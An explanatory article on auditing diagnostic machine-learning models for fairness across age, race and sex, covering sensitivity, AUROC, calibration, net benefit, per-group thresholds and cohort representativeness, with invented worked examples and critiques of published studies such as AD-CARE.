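# Auditing a diagnostic model for fairness by age, race and gender across several cohorts

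## How a fairness audit of a diagnostic model works

In a fairness audit of a diagnostic model, auditors test a finished model on patients with known diagnoses and report the results separately for each group. They group patients by a sensitive attribute, such as age, race, sex or gender, as given in the patients' records. Machine-learning researchers also call this disaggregated evaluation.

Auditors split the results by group because an average over all patients can hide a model's failures in some of them. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a stress test of audit methods on synthetic patients, cites a 2021 study of chest X-ray models by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Those models missed disease most often in patients from overlapping minority groups, even where overall performance was high. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021)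 calls evaluations split by group conceptually simple, but adds that some of the designers' choices affect the results and therefore the conclusions they support.

### From a score to a decision

A diagnostic classifier takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, test results or scans, and returns a score, usually an estimated probability that the patient has the disease. To act on the score, the clinic needs a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model classifies a patient as positive. Those patients might get a biopsy or a referral, and the rest go home.

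Setting the threshold at which a predicted risk changes a patient's treatment is a medical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use that estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could run the same model on the same woman and treat her differently. The results of a fairness audit at one threshold may therefore not hold at another.

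The following example uses a classifier for a single disease, with a threshold of 0.20. The classifier and all its numbers, here and in later sections, are invented. Hospital A runs it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Sorting the patients by diagnosis and by the model's prediction gives a confusion table.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
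| Model negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as positive, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Many papers give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 90% here. Positive predictive value is the share of patients classified as positive who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

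Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had it, and sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same, the model would flag 16 patients correctly and 98 incorrectly, and positive predictive value would fall to 14%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be higher for a model that detects no cases at all. The classifier scores 89% at Hospital A, where a model that never flagged anyone would score 90%.

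Moving the threshold changes all of these figures but not the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. Hospital A's patients form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. If the patient with the disease scores higher in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Ranking patients no better than chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking them perfectly gives 1.

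Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency of disease. Among patients with scores near 0.30, about 30 in 100 should have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the validation data that Van Calster and colleagues use. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

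### The steps of an audit

The auditors first fix the model and its threshold, so that neither changes during the audit. If they adjusted either after seeing the results, they would be developing the model further and would need new patients to test it on. For the same reason, the audit should use patients whose data were not used to train the model. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) audited three models, two of which were developed with data from the same American screening trial that supplied the test scans. They removed every scan in the training set of one of these two, Sybil, and for the other, Venkadesh21, they used only predictions on scans held out from training. That left 5,911 scans from 3,492 people.

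Auditors next compare each cohort with the target population, the patients on whom doctors will use the model. A cohort is a set of patients that one hospital, registry or study assembles under its own entry rules, so it may differ from the target population. The lung cancer trial, for example, admitted only people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. The invented classifier's target population is all adults whose doctors suspect the disease. Its auditors have three cohorts, from a large city hospital (Hospital A), a smaller regional hospital (Hospital B) and a research study that recruits volunteers.

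Besides the model's score, the auditors then need each patient's group membership and true diagnosis, or the nearest thing to that diagnosis. They usually take group membership from a form or a medical record. The test, expert reading or record that provides the diagnosis is called the reference standard. At the two invented hospitals, it is the diagnosis in the patient's record. In the volunteer study, a panel of specialists examines everyone.

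After that the work is arithmetic. The auditors build a separate confusion table for each group in each cohort and compute the same measures from each. For sensitivity by sex, the invented audit gives these results:

| Cohort | Women with the disease whom the model flags | Men with the disease whom the model flags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 points |
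| Hospital B | 30 of 40 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 10 points |
| Volunteer study | 27 of 30 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0 points |

The last column holds the performance gap, the difference in a stated performance measure between two groups. With several groups, such as age bands, auditors often report the difference between the best and worst groups. The term doesn't imply a cause or assign blame, and it means little unless the measure is named. At Hospital A, the model misses a larger share of women with the disease than of men with it, but it raises more false alarms among men, flagging 54 of 450 men without the disease (12%) and 36 of 450 women without it (8%).

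### A real example: AD-CARE

*AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alzheimer's diagnosis system of the same name, built around large language models. One language model selects which analysis tools to run based on the patient's available data, which may include memory tests, brain scans, spinal fluid results or genetic data. Another combines the tools' outputs with diagnostic guidelines and writes a report. The diagnosis is one of three labels: cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment, or Alzheimer's disease. The team evaluated these labels, so the results don't include AUROC or calibration.

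The test covered 10,303 cases from six cohorts. Four were public research collections: ADNI (5,195 cases), NACC (1,972), AIBL (1,635) and OASIS (822). The other two came from hospitals in China, with 469 and 210 cases. The team counted repeat visits by one person as independent cases, so there were fewer people than cases. The reference standard was each cohort's clinical diagnosis. Hou and colleagues trained no model for the evaluation, but one of the system's tools, which forecasts how a patient's brain scan will change, had been trained on ADNI and OASIS scans. Results from those two cohorts are therefore a less independent test than the rest.

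Overall accuracy was 84.9%, ranging from 80.4% to 98.8% between cohorts. It was highest in OASIS, which supplied no cases of mild cognitive impairment. Telling healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease is presumably easier when nobody in the cohort falls in between.

Hou and colleagues compared three racial groups (Asian, Black and White) and four age bands (under 65, 65–74, 75–84, and 85 or over). They report the share of men in each cohort but no results by sex. They used accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria for a useful measure. For each of the four measures, Hou and colleagues calculated the spread between groups, using the standard deviation and the gap between the best and worst groups, and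 did the same for five general-purpose language models. AD-CARE's average spread was 21% to 68% lower than the language models' across racial groups and 28% to 51% lower across age bands.

This comparison is useful because it shows that, on these cases, AD-CARE's results generally varied less from group to group than those of competing systems. But Hou and colleagues also write that the system "mitigates performance disparities" and "maintains fairness with respect to both race and age", and that it limits systematic bias in specific populations. Those claims are stronger than the results support. A spread half as wide as a competitor's can still be wide, and the analysis doesn't define how small a gap must be to count as fair. The claim about bias in populations also requires the cases to be representative of patients outside the six cohorts, and the team acknowledges that the cohorts mainly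 represent people examined in research settings or specialist hospitals.

The paper also suggests that AD-CARE is less likely to systematically over- or under-diagnose Alzheimer's disease in any racial group. The sensitivity figures cannot show this, because they are averages over all three labels. Two groups could have the same average even if the system missed Alzheimer's disease much more often in one of them.

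The race comparison is also hard to interpret because each of the Chinese hospitals' cohorts comes from a single racial group. Alzheimer's disease accounts for 58% of the cases at one hospital and 75% at the other, against 20% in ADNI. The fairness results give one value per racial group, with no breakdown by cohort, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races, or cancel one out. The table of patient characteristics also doesn't give the number of patients of each race, so readers can't tell whether any group is too small for reliable results. Hou and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that they did not account for education, language, income or other illnesses, and that AD-CARE will probably still need dedicated fairness work.

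### Four claims that a gap can support

The phrase "maintains fairness" covers several claims that need different evidence. The invented Hospital A, with its 20-point gap in sensitivity between women and men, can illustrate how these claims differ.

Auditors can establish that a gap exists in these data by counting. The model flagged 35 of 50 ill women and 45 of 50 ill men, so if the records are right, the difference is indisputable. A finding of no gap is harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues give three possible explanations, all of which produce the same printed output: the disparity is really absent, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity.

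The claim that **the gap exists in the target population** is about patients whom nobody has tested. Chance and the way patients reach Hospital A could each have produced part of the 20-point gap. The volunteer study found no gap, and it is unclear which cohort better resembles the people on whom doctors will use the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when some patients are more likely than others to enter the data, a comparison between groups may be invalid unless the auditors state how that selection works. The evidence can be weak even without selection problems, as in the lung cancer audit. With specificity set at 90%, Venkadesh21 had a sensitivity of 0.39 for Black participants and 0.69 for White participants. Only 28 of the malignant scans came from Black participants,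 and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in that group ran from 0.23 to 0.59.

Showing what caused the gap requires evidence from outside the comparison. The women at Hospital A may have come in with milder disease, or the developers may have trained the model mostly on men, and the confusion tables would look the same either way. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) is more cautious about causes than the AD-CARE paper. Across the age bands in its data, the share of cases in which the predicted event occurred rose from 0.265 to 0.599, while AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87. The paper says this pattern is consistent with differences in case mix (each group's severity, symptoms, other illnesses and disease frequency) but does not establish case mix as the cause. Most of its confidence intervals overlap, and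 it notes that overlap is not a formal test of equal performance.

Calling a gap between demographic groups unfair is partly a moral judgement, and Gaur and colleagues separate the statistical work from the ethical. They first looked for gaps between groups, then checked whether clinical risk factors could explain them. Sybil's AUROC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men, and neither this gap nor the one in Venkadesh21's sensitivity disappeared when they accounted for the available risk factors. They conclude that the differences "may be classified" as unfair under JustEFAB, an ethical framework. That conclusion depends on their choice of framework and on which risk factors the trial recorded. They note that bias can show up in statistics, but fairness depends on the values and priorities of the people affected.

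Pfohl and colleagues go further. They judge fairness by how the policy that uses a model affects patients, and deny that it is a property of the model itself. They also show that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between groups, even if the data are representative. On this view, an auditor who knows that the model missed 15 ill women at Hospital A also needs to know what happens to them next. A woman who gets a second test within a week is harmed far less than one who waits a year for one.

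## Four kinds of performance gap and what each means

The auditors at Hospital A found a gap in sensitivity between women and men. They could also have compared how well the model ranks patients within each group (AUROC), whether a given score means the same risk in both groups (calibration), and how much good the resulting decisions do (net benefit). These comparisons can give conflicting results for the same model and patients.

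### One shift in scores, measured four ways

Suppose the invented classifier returns a raw score instead of a probability. Groups A and B (unrelated to Hospitals A and B) each contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. In group A, healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1), and ill patients' scores follow N(2,1). In group B, both curves are 0.5 lower, at N(−0.5,1) and N(1.5,1). The clinic wants to act on any risk of 10% or more. The developers calculated from group A's data that a 10% risk corresponds to a score of 1, and the clinic uses that threshold for everyone.

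The two groups have the same AUROC. In group A, the score of a randomly chosen ill patient minus that of a randomly chosen healthy patient has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In group B, the shift of 0.5 cancels in the subtraction, so the AUROC is also 0.92.

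The error rates do differ at a threshold of 1. Sensitivity is 84% in group A and 69% in group B, and the false positive rate is 16% in group A and 7% in group B. The model therefore misses 16 of the 100 ill patients in group A and 31 of the 100 in group B, but it raises fewer false alarms in group B. Accuracy is higher in group B, at 91% compared with 84%, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one.

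Calibration also differs. In group A, a score of 1 lies halfway between the two means, where it is equally typical of ill and healthy patients, so the patient's risk stays at the group's 10%. In group B, the halfway point is 0.5, and a score of 1 is about 2.7 times as typical of ill patients as of healthy ones. That raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 2.7:9, a risk of 23%. Patients in group B must therefore be at more than twice the risk of those in group A before the clinic acts.

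Net benefit puts the cases found and the false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of ill patients whom the model flags, FP the number of healthy patients whom it flags, and p the risk at which the clinic thinks action becomes worthwhile. The last fraction weights false alarms against found cases. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the value of each possible outcome. At a risk of exactly p, the expected gain from treatment equals the expected loss, so the loss from treating a healthy patient must be p/(1 − p) times the gain from treating an ill one. At p = 0.1, the harm of one false alarm is a ninth of the benefit of one found case.

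Out of 1,000 patients in group A, the model flags 84 who are ill and 143 who are healthy, for a net benefit of 0.068. Out of 1,000 in group B, it flags 69 who are ill and 60 who are healthy, for a net benefit of 0.062. The difference is equivalent to finding about six more ill patients per 1,000 in group A, so the 15 extra missed cases in group B outweigh its 83 fewer false alarms. A clinic with a higher p would give false alarms more weight and could reach the opposite conclusion.

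Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 removes all of these differences except the one in what a score means:

| | Group A, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| Risk at the threshold | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| Net benefit at p = 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.068 |

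A score of 1 still means 10% in one group and 23% in the other, which matters if doctors read the score itself. Adding 0.5 to every score in group B would fix that too.

A gap in ranking is harder to remove. Suppose instead that the scores of group B's healthy patients followed N(0,1), as in group A, but those of its ill patients followed N(1.5,1). The AUROC would fall to 0.86. A threshold of 0.5 would raise sensitivity to 84%, but the false positive rate would be 31%, and no threshold would lift net benefit above 0.055. The model separates ill from healthy patients less well in group B, and only a better model or better information could improve the separation.

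Good calibration over all patients doesn't guarantee good calibration in each group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 0.5. The model gives 50 people a risk of 0.8, and 40 of them are ill. It gives the other 50 a risk of 0.2, and 10 of them are ill, so calibration is perfect overall. But only 4 of the 10 high-scoring men are ill, while 6 of the 10 low-scoring women are. By the formula above, net benefit among the men is −0.04, so the clinic would do better to treat none of them. Among the women it is 0.64, less than the 0.68 from treating them all.

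### Net benefit when one group has more disease

Groups A and B have the same disease frequency, which makes their net benefits easy to compare. When frequencies differ, the plain formula can mislead. A perfect model finds every case and raises no false alarms, so its net benefit equals the disease frequency, which is 0.10 in a group where 10% are ill and 0.05 where 5% are. That gap does not reflect a difference in the model's quality. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also point out that treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does more harm where more people are ill.

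Their alternative, subgroup net benefit, puts the disease frequency back in:

subgroup net benefit = (1 − π) + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group with the disease, and λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). An untreated group scores 1 if everyone in it is healthy and 0 if everyone is ill.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, using data on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Doctors would refer anyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more to a lifestyle programme, which the team assumed would prevent 58% of cases. The results are per 10,000 people:

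| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Referral by the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The model helped every group, the Asian group most, and narrowed the gap between White and Asian people from 421 to 373. The remaining gap mostly reflects a difference in how common diabetes is, which existed before anyone used the model. An auditor who reported only the second column could mistake that gap for a fault in the model, so the change between the columns is more useful. When the team tested a version without ethnicity as an input, it underestimated risk in the Asian group, which lost 32 of the 55 points it had gained.

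These figures depend on λ, and the team used one value for all ethnic groups. If the programme worked less well for some groups, the comparison would change. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. Net benefit adds up gains and losses, so it cannot represent risk aversion, such as a patient's willingness to accept a slightly worse average result to avoid a small chance of disaster.

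### Chest X-ray models differ at the threshold

The score shift also occurs in practice. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 133 models, using 702,206 images from 10 public datasets. Of these models, 117 detect findings such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, eight classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, and eight detect glaucoma on images of the retina. In each model, an encoder, a network that other researchers had already trained, turns the image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier turns those numbers into a score. The team set one threshold per model, at 80% sensitivity in a separate set of images, and applied it to all groups.

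For each model, the researchers measured the gap between the best and worst group. This gap can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive one even when a model works equally well for every group. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, they resampled patients from the test set 1,000 times with replacement, keeping all of each patient's images together. In each sample, they took each group's result and subtracted the same group's result in the full test set. If a group's false positive rate was 0.20 in the full set and 0.22 in the sample, the remainder was 0.02. The subtraction removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only sampling noise, so the largest remainder minus the smallest is one example of a gap that arises by chance. They counted an observed gap as statistically significant if very few of the 1,000 chance gaps were as large, after correcting for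 testing many models.

When patients have several images each, an audit that treats every image as a separate patient can find "significant" gaps where none exist. The team checked this by shuffling the race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance, and running the test again. A sound test should then raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. For gaps in the false positive rate, the team's test, which kept each patient's images together, did so 5.2% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated every image as a separate patient.

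Two of the chest X-ray datasets record race: MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital. The results for race were as follows:

| Race gap in | Patients | Models with a significant gap (of 117) | Median gap | Median gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Boston | 0 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| AUROC | Stanford | 0 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
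| AUROC | Both together | 40 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| False positive rate | Boston | 107 | 0.118 | 0.038 |
| False positive rate | Stanford | 54 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| False positive rate | Both together | 117 | 0.210 | 0.030 |

In Boston, for every 100 X-rays without the finding, the typical model produced 12 more false positives in one racial group than in another. The hospitals treat different mixes of patients, so combining their data made the gaps look larger and produced 40 significant gaps in AUROC that neither hospital showed alone. The gap in false positive rates was still significant in 88 models when the team compared only patients from the same hospital and age band with the same X-ray view.

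The figures for Boston patients under 40 resemble those for groups A and B. Among White patients, the typical model flagged 70 of 100 X-rays with the finding and 28 of 100 without it. Among Hispanic or Latino patients, it flagged 50 of 100 with the finding and 13 of 100 without it. Hispanic or Latino patients therefore had fewer false alarms but more missed findings. Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure calibration or net benefit, so we can't tell from their results which group loses more.

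There is weaker evidence that this pattern is general. If a shift in scores explained the gaps, the groups should also differ in sensitivity, but no race gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital. Fewer X-rays have a given finding than lack it, so the sensitivity estimates are presumably noisier. The team instead counted how often the same racial group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity. This happened in 60 of the 117 models in Boston, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. At Stanford the count was only 48, compared with an expected 39. All the models were tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent.

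The zeros for AUROC also don't show that the models rank patients equally well in every racial group. For each test, the team reports a critical value, roughly the smallest gap that would be significant before the correction for multiple tests. The median critical value was 0.082 in Boston and 0.065 at Stanford, so the typical Boston gap of 0.060 could be real and still not reach significance. In a further experiment, the team shuffled the race labels, then added random noise to the smallest group's scores so that the model ranked patients in that group less accurately. The test detected the gap only 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the median gap was 0.078. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that a difference may exist even when it is not significant. They recommend that future studies choose in advance how small a gap counts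 as equality and then test for it in larger cohorts.

The same problem affects their results for skin and eye images. None of the 56 AUROC gaps was significant, but the typical critical value, the gap needed for significance, ranged from 0.074 to 0.097 for skin type, race and ethnicity.

The team also tested whether the encoders caused the gaps. They trained 22 encoders, some on data with equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category and some on radiologists' reports with the demographic terms removed, and added one untrained encoder with random weights. None of the 299 models built on these encoders had a significant race gap in AUROC within either hospital, but 259 had a significant race gap in false positive rate in Boston and 140 had one at Stanford. The median gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 0.096 with race-balanced encoders, 0.093 with the random encoder and 0.092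 with the public ones, so balancing the encoder's training data did not reduce the gap. All of these models still learned their final step from the same labelled images, so the experiment does not rule out those images or labels as a cause.

Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models. Unlike with race, the ranking itself was often worse in some age groups, and a new threshold could not fully make up for that. AUROC differed significantly between women and men in only one of five datasets, the Spanish collection PadChest, where eight models showed a gap. Seven of these detect an enlarged heart, and they ranked women's X-rays better than men's. Sex gaps in the false positive rate were much more common and appeared in 93 of 117 models in Boston.

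### Ranking errors between groups

A within-group AUROC compares ill patients only with healthy patients from the same group. But clinics often put everyone in one queue, where an ill patient from group B competes with healthy patients from group A. In the invented example, an ill patient from group B outranks a healthy one from group A with probability 0.86, while an ill patient from group A outranks a healthy one from group B with probability 0.96. Researchers call these probabilities cross-group AUROCs. They reveal the shift that the within-group AUROCs, both 0.92, don't show.

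They also multiply quickly, since four groups produce 16 values. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single number per group in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Their group-level AUROC uses every pair of one ill and one healthy person in which at least one belongs to the group. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation that predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using health records from 166,088 Americans. The within-group AUROC was almost the same for Hispanic or Latino people (0.781) and everyone recorded as not Hispanic or Latino (0.777), but the group-level values were 0.710 and 0.785. Of the three racial groups compared, Asian people had the highest within-group AUROC, at 0.785, but the lowest group-level one, at 0.710, compared with 0.790 for Black people and 0.789 for White people.

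The same paper contains a reason to doubt those gaps. Wang and colleagues also computed a version of the measure for follow-up data, based on whether the person who fell ill sooner had the higher score. On that version, Asian people had the best result of the three racial groups (0.840, against 0.765 and 0.767), and Hispanic or Latino people did better than the rest (0.841 against 0.775). The two versions rank the groups in opposite orders, so which group appears disadvantaged would depend on which version an auditor chose. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as "related but not identical".

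The group-level measure can also fail to reveal a shift in scores between groups, which is the problem it is meant to detect. If groups A and B are equal in size, both get a group-level AUROC of 0.91, because the measure combines pairs with an ill patient from B and a healthy one from A with pairs the other way round. The low figure for one kind of pair and the high figure for the other then average out identically for both groups. The two cross-group values are more informative about such a shift, as are error rates and calibration. Wang and colleagues warn against using their measure alone or relying on it for small groups.

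### What a review of fairness measures recommends

Auditors need a way to choose among the many fairness measures. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, screened 820 records, included 42 studies and extracted 63 measures, only 19 of which were made for health care. Forty-eight compare a model's predictions with the true diagnoses. The other 15 compare only the predictions, for example by checking whether the model flags the same share of each group. Thirty-three of the 63 depend on a threshold, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness.

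The reviewers rated each measure as recommended under stated conditions, to be used with caution, or inadvisable:

| Comparison between groups | Rating |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended if paired with a measure of calibration |
| Cross-group AUROC | Inadvisable until researchers have validated it further |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Use with caution, and report them together |
| Both error rates merged into one number | Inadvisable |
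| Calibration | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Accuracy or F1 | Inadvisable |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

The first row fits the invented example, where AUROC alone would have missed everything. The ratings also cast further doubt on the fairness analysis of AD-CARE, the Alzheimer's system, because the reviewers rate three of its measures as inadvisable: accuracy, F1 and the standard deviation of sensitivity between groups. Their rating of F1 is not independent of the earlier guidance that rejected it, because Van Calster and Collins co-wrote both.

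The ratings are expert judgements. Matos and colleagues did not test the measures on data, and they call for simulations and studies to do so. Their reasoning for supporting subgroup net benefit is sound, but they found the measure in only one preprint and say it needs more testing. They rate cross-group AUROC as inadvisable mostly because too few people have studied it in medicine, which is a weaker criticism than showing that it misleads.

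They also question whether equal performance across groups should be the goal. A drop in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may affect patients very differently from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60, although the gap is the same size. They would rather set a minimum performance that a model must reach in every group.

### Should each group have its own threshold?

If a gap arises at the threshold, the obvious remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the invented example, this works. The clinic finds 15 more cases per 1,000 patients in group B, with extra false alarms but within the trade-off it has already said it will accept, and group A loses nothing. Changing thresholds also takes little work, because nobody has to retrain the model. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain anything, though they did not test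 whether new thresholds would remove the gaps they found.

Separate thresholds can also direct scarce resources to people who need them more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined lung cancer screening with enough scans for only 3% of the population, varying the threshold separately for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. Among the most efficient combinations, subgroup net benefit in the most deprived fifth varied by up to 4.2 per 10,000 people, while overall net benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000.

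But raising a threshold can also close a gap by making things worse. Raising group A's threshold to 1.5 would cut its sensitivity to 69%, the same as group B's. In group A, 15 more patients would go undetected, and nobody in group B would be better off. Critics call this levelling down. Similarly, in the diabetes study, a simulated policy of referring a random 5% of people narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 25 points by harming both groups. Either change would look like progress in an audit that reports only the size of the gap.

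A cardiovascular screening audit shows what equal sensitivity can cost. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained models to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to an American health survey. With a single threshold, their main model detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. They then chose a threshold for each group so that sensitivity would be roughly equal. The arrows show the change from one threshold to several:

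| Separate thresholds by | Gap in sensitivity (points) | Overall specificity | Gap in positive predictive value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 12.8 → 1.3 | 67.9% → 66.3% | 3.8 → 7.0 |
| Race or ethnicity | 24.3 → 8.2 | 68.4% → 67.7% | 8.3 → 15.9 |
| Age band | 59.7 → 7.3 | 68.4% → 55.9% | 2.4 → 15.0 |

The sex-based and race-based thresholds lowered specificity only slightly, adding 16 and 7 false alarms, respectively, per 1,000 people who had never had a heart attack. The age-based thresholds added 125 per 1,000. Overall sensitivity barely changed in any of the three cases, so the thresholds found about as many heart attacks as before. The gap in positive predictive value grew in all three cases, which means that the chance that a person with a positive result had really had a heart attack varied more between groups.

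In the invented example, lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 makes the clinic act at a 10% risk in both groups, and sensitivity also becomes equal because the groups differ only by a shift in scores. Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead aimed for equal sensitivity across age groups. When one group is at much lower risk, as young adults are for heart attacks, equalising sensitivity forces the clinic to act on risks it would ignore in anyone else. Separate thresholds are therefore much easier to justify when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups than when the goal is to make error rates match. An auditor can tell which situation applies by first checking calibration in each group.

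The best choice also depends on how the clinic uses the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, whereas a doctor who reads the score and applies one threshold needs it to be well calibrated. Roy and colleagues put equal rates of missed cases first for early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while holding the number of alarms fixed, but prioritize calibration within each group for predicting deaths in hospital.

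Even where equal sensitivity is the right target, reaching it may do little for patients. Anderson and colleagues studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers had replaced race with two other inputs, the child's history of such infections and the duration of the fever. The new version significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others, and it changed the catheter recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others. The researchers then modelled the children's later outcomes, valuing each by its financial cost. The difference in expected outcome between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale where the average was 0.95, but this change was not statistically significant. They conclude that the fairer predictions did not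 lead to fairer outcomes, though with so few children the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

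## Whom the cohorts represent

Auditors measure gaps among the patients in their cohorts, but a clinic needs to know about the patients it will treat. A cohort represents a target population if it resembles that population in everything that affects the result in question. Whether a cohort is representative therefore depends on the target population as well as the cohort. Patients at a specialist clinic may represent that clinic's future patients well, but not everyone in the region with the same symptoms.

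Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to define the target population before they calculate how many patients they need. If auditors can't sample that population at random, they should describe their findings as applying to the population they did sample.

Representativeness differs from diversity, which means that many groups are present, and from balance, which means that the groups are equally large. Suppose 70% of the target population are women, and auditors draw 500 women and 500 men from it at random. The sample has the wrong share of women, but the sensitivity for each sex and the gap between them are still right, apart from chance. Only the average over both sexes needs correcting. Singh and colleagues describe this kind of sampling and add that the best group sizes are not necessarily equal. A cohort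 of 500 women and 500 men who answered an advertisement would be just as balanced, but it might not represent the women or the men whom doctors will test.

### Why matching age, race and gender is not enough

If a cohort has the same mix of ages, races and genders as the target population, it is tempting to conclude that its performance gaps carry over. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Each group makes up the same share of the cohort as of the target population.
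2. Within each group, the cohort's patients resemble those in the target population in everything that affects the model's performance.
3. The model therefore performs as well for each group in the target population as it does in the cohort.
4. The gaps between groups are therefore the same in both.

Steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2, but step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because it depends on which patients from each group are in the cohort and the match in demographics only covers how many. Step 2 therefore needs separate evidence. It is false whenever patients' chances of entering the cohort and the model's performance both vary with how ill patients are or how easily they can get care.

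Suppose, for example, that the invented classifier finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. Its target population is still all adults whose doctors suspect the disease. This population contains two equally large groups, A and B, and 40% of the ill people in each have severe disease. The auditors test 200 ill patients from each group at a specialist clinic, so the cohort matches the population's demographics.

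In both groups, 400 of every 1,000 ill people have severe cases and 600 have mild ones. Family doctors send 60% of the severe cases in each group to the clinic. They also send 40% of the mild cases in group A but only 10% of those in group B, perhaps because group B lives further away. For every 1,000 ill people in group A, the clinic therefore sees 240 severe and 240 mild cases, so half are severe. For group B, it sees 240 severe and 60 mild cases, so 80% are severe.

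| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases at the clinic | 50% | 80% | |
| Sensitivity at the clinic | 77.5% | 88% | 10.5 points |
| Severe cases in the target population | 40% | 40% | |
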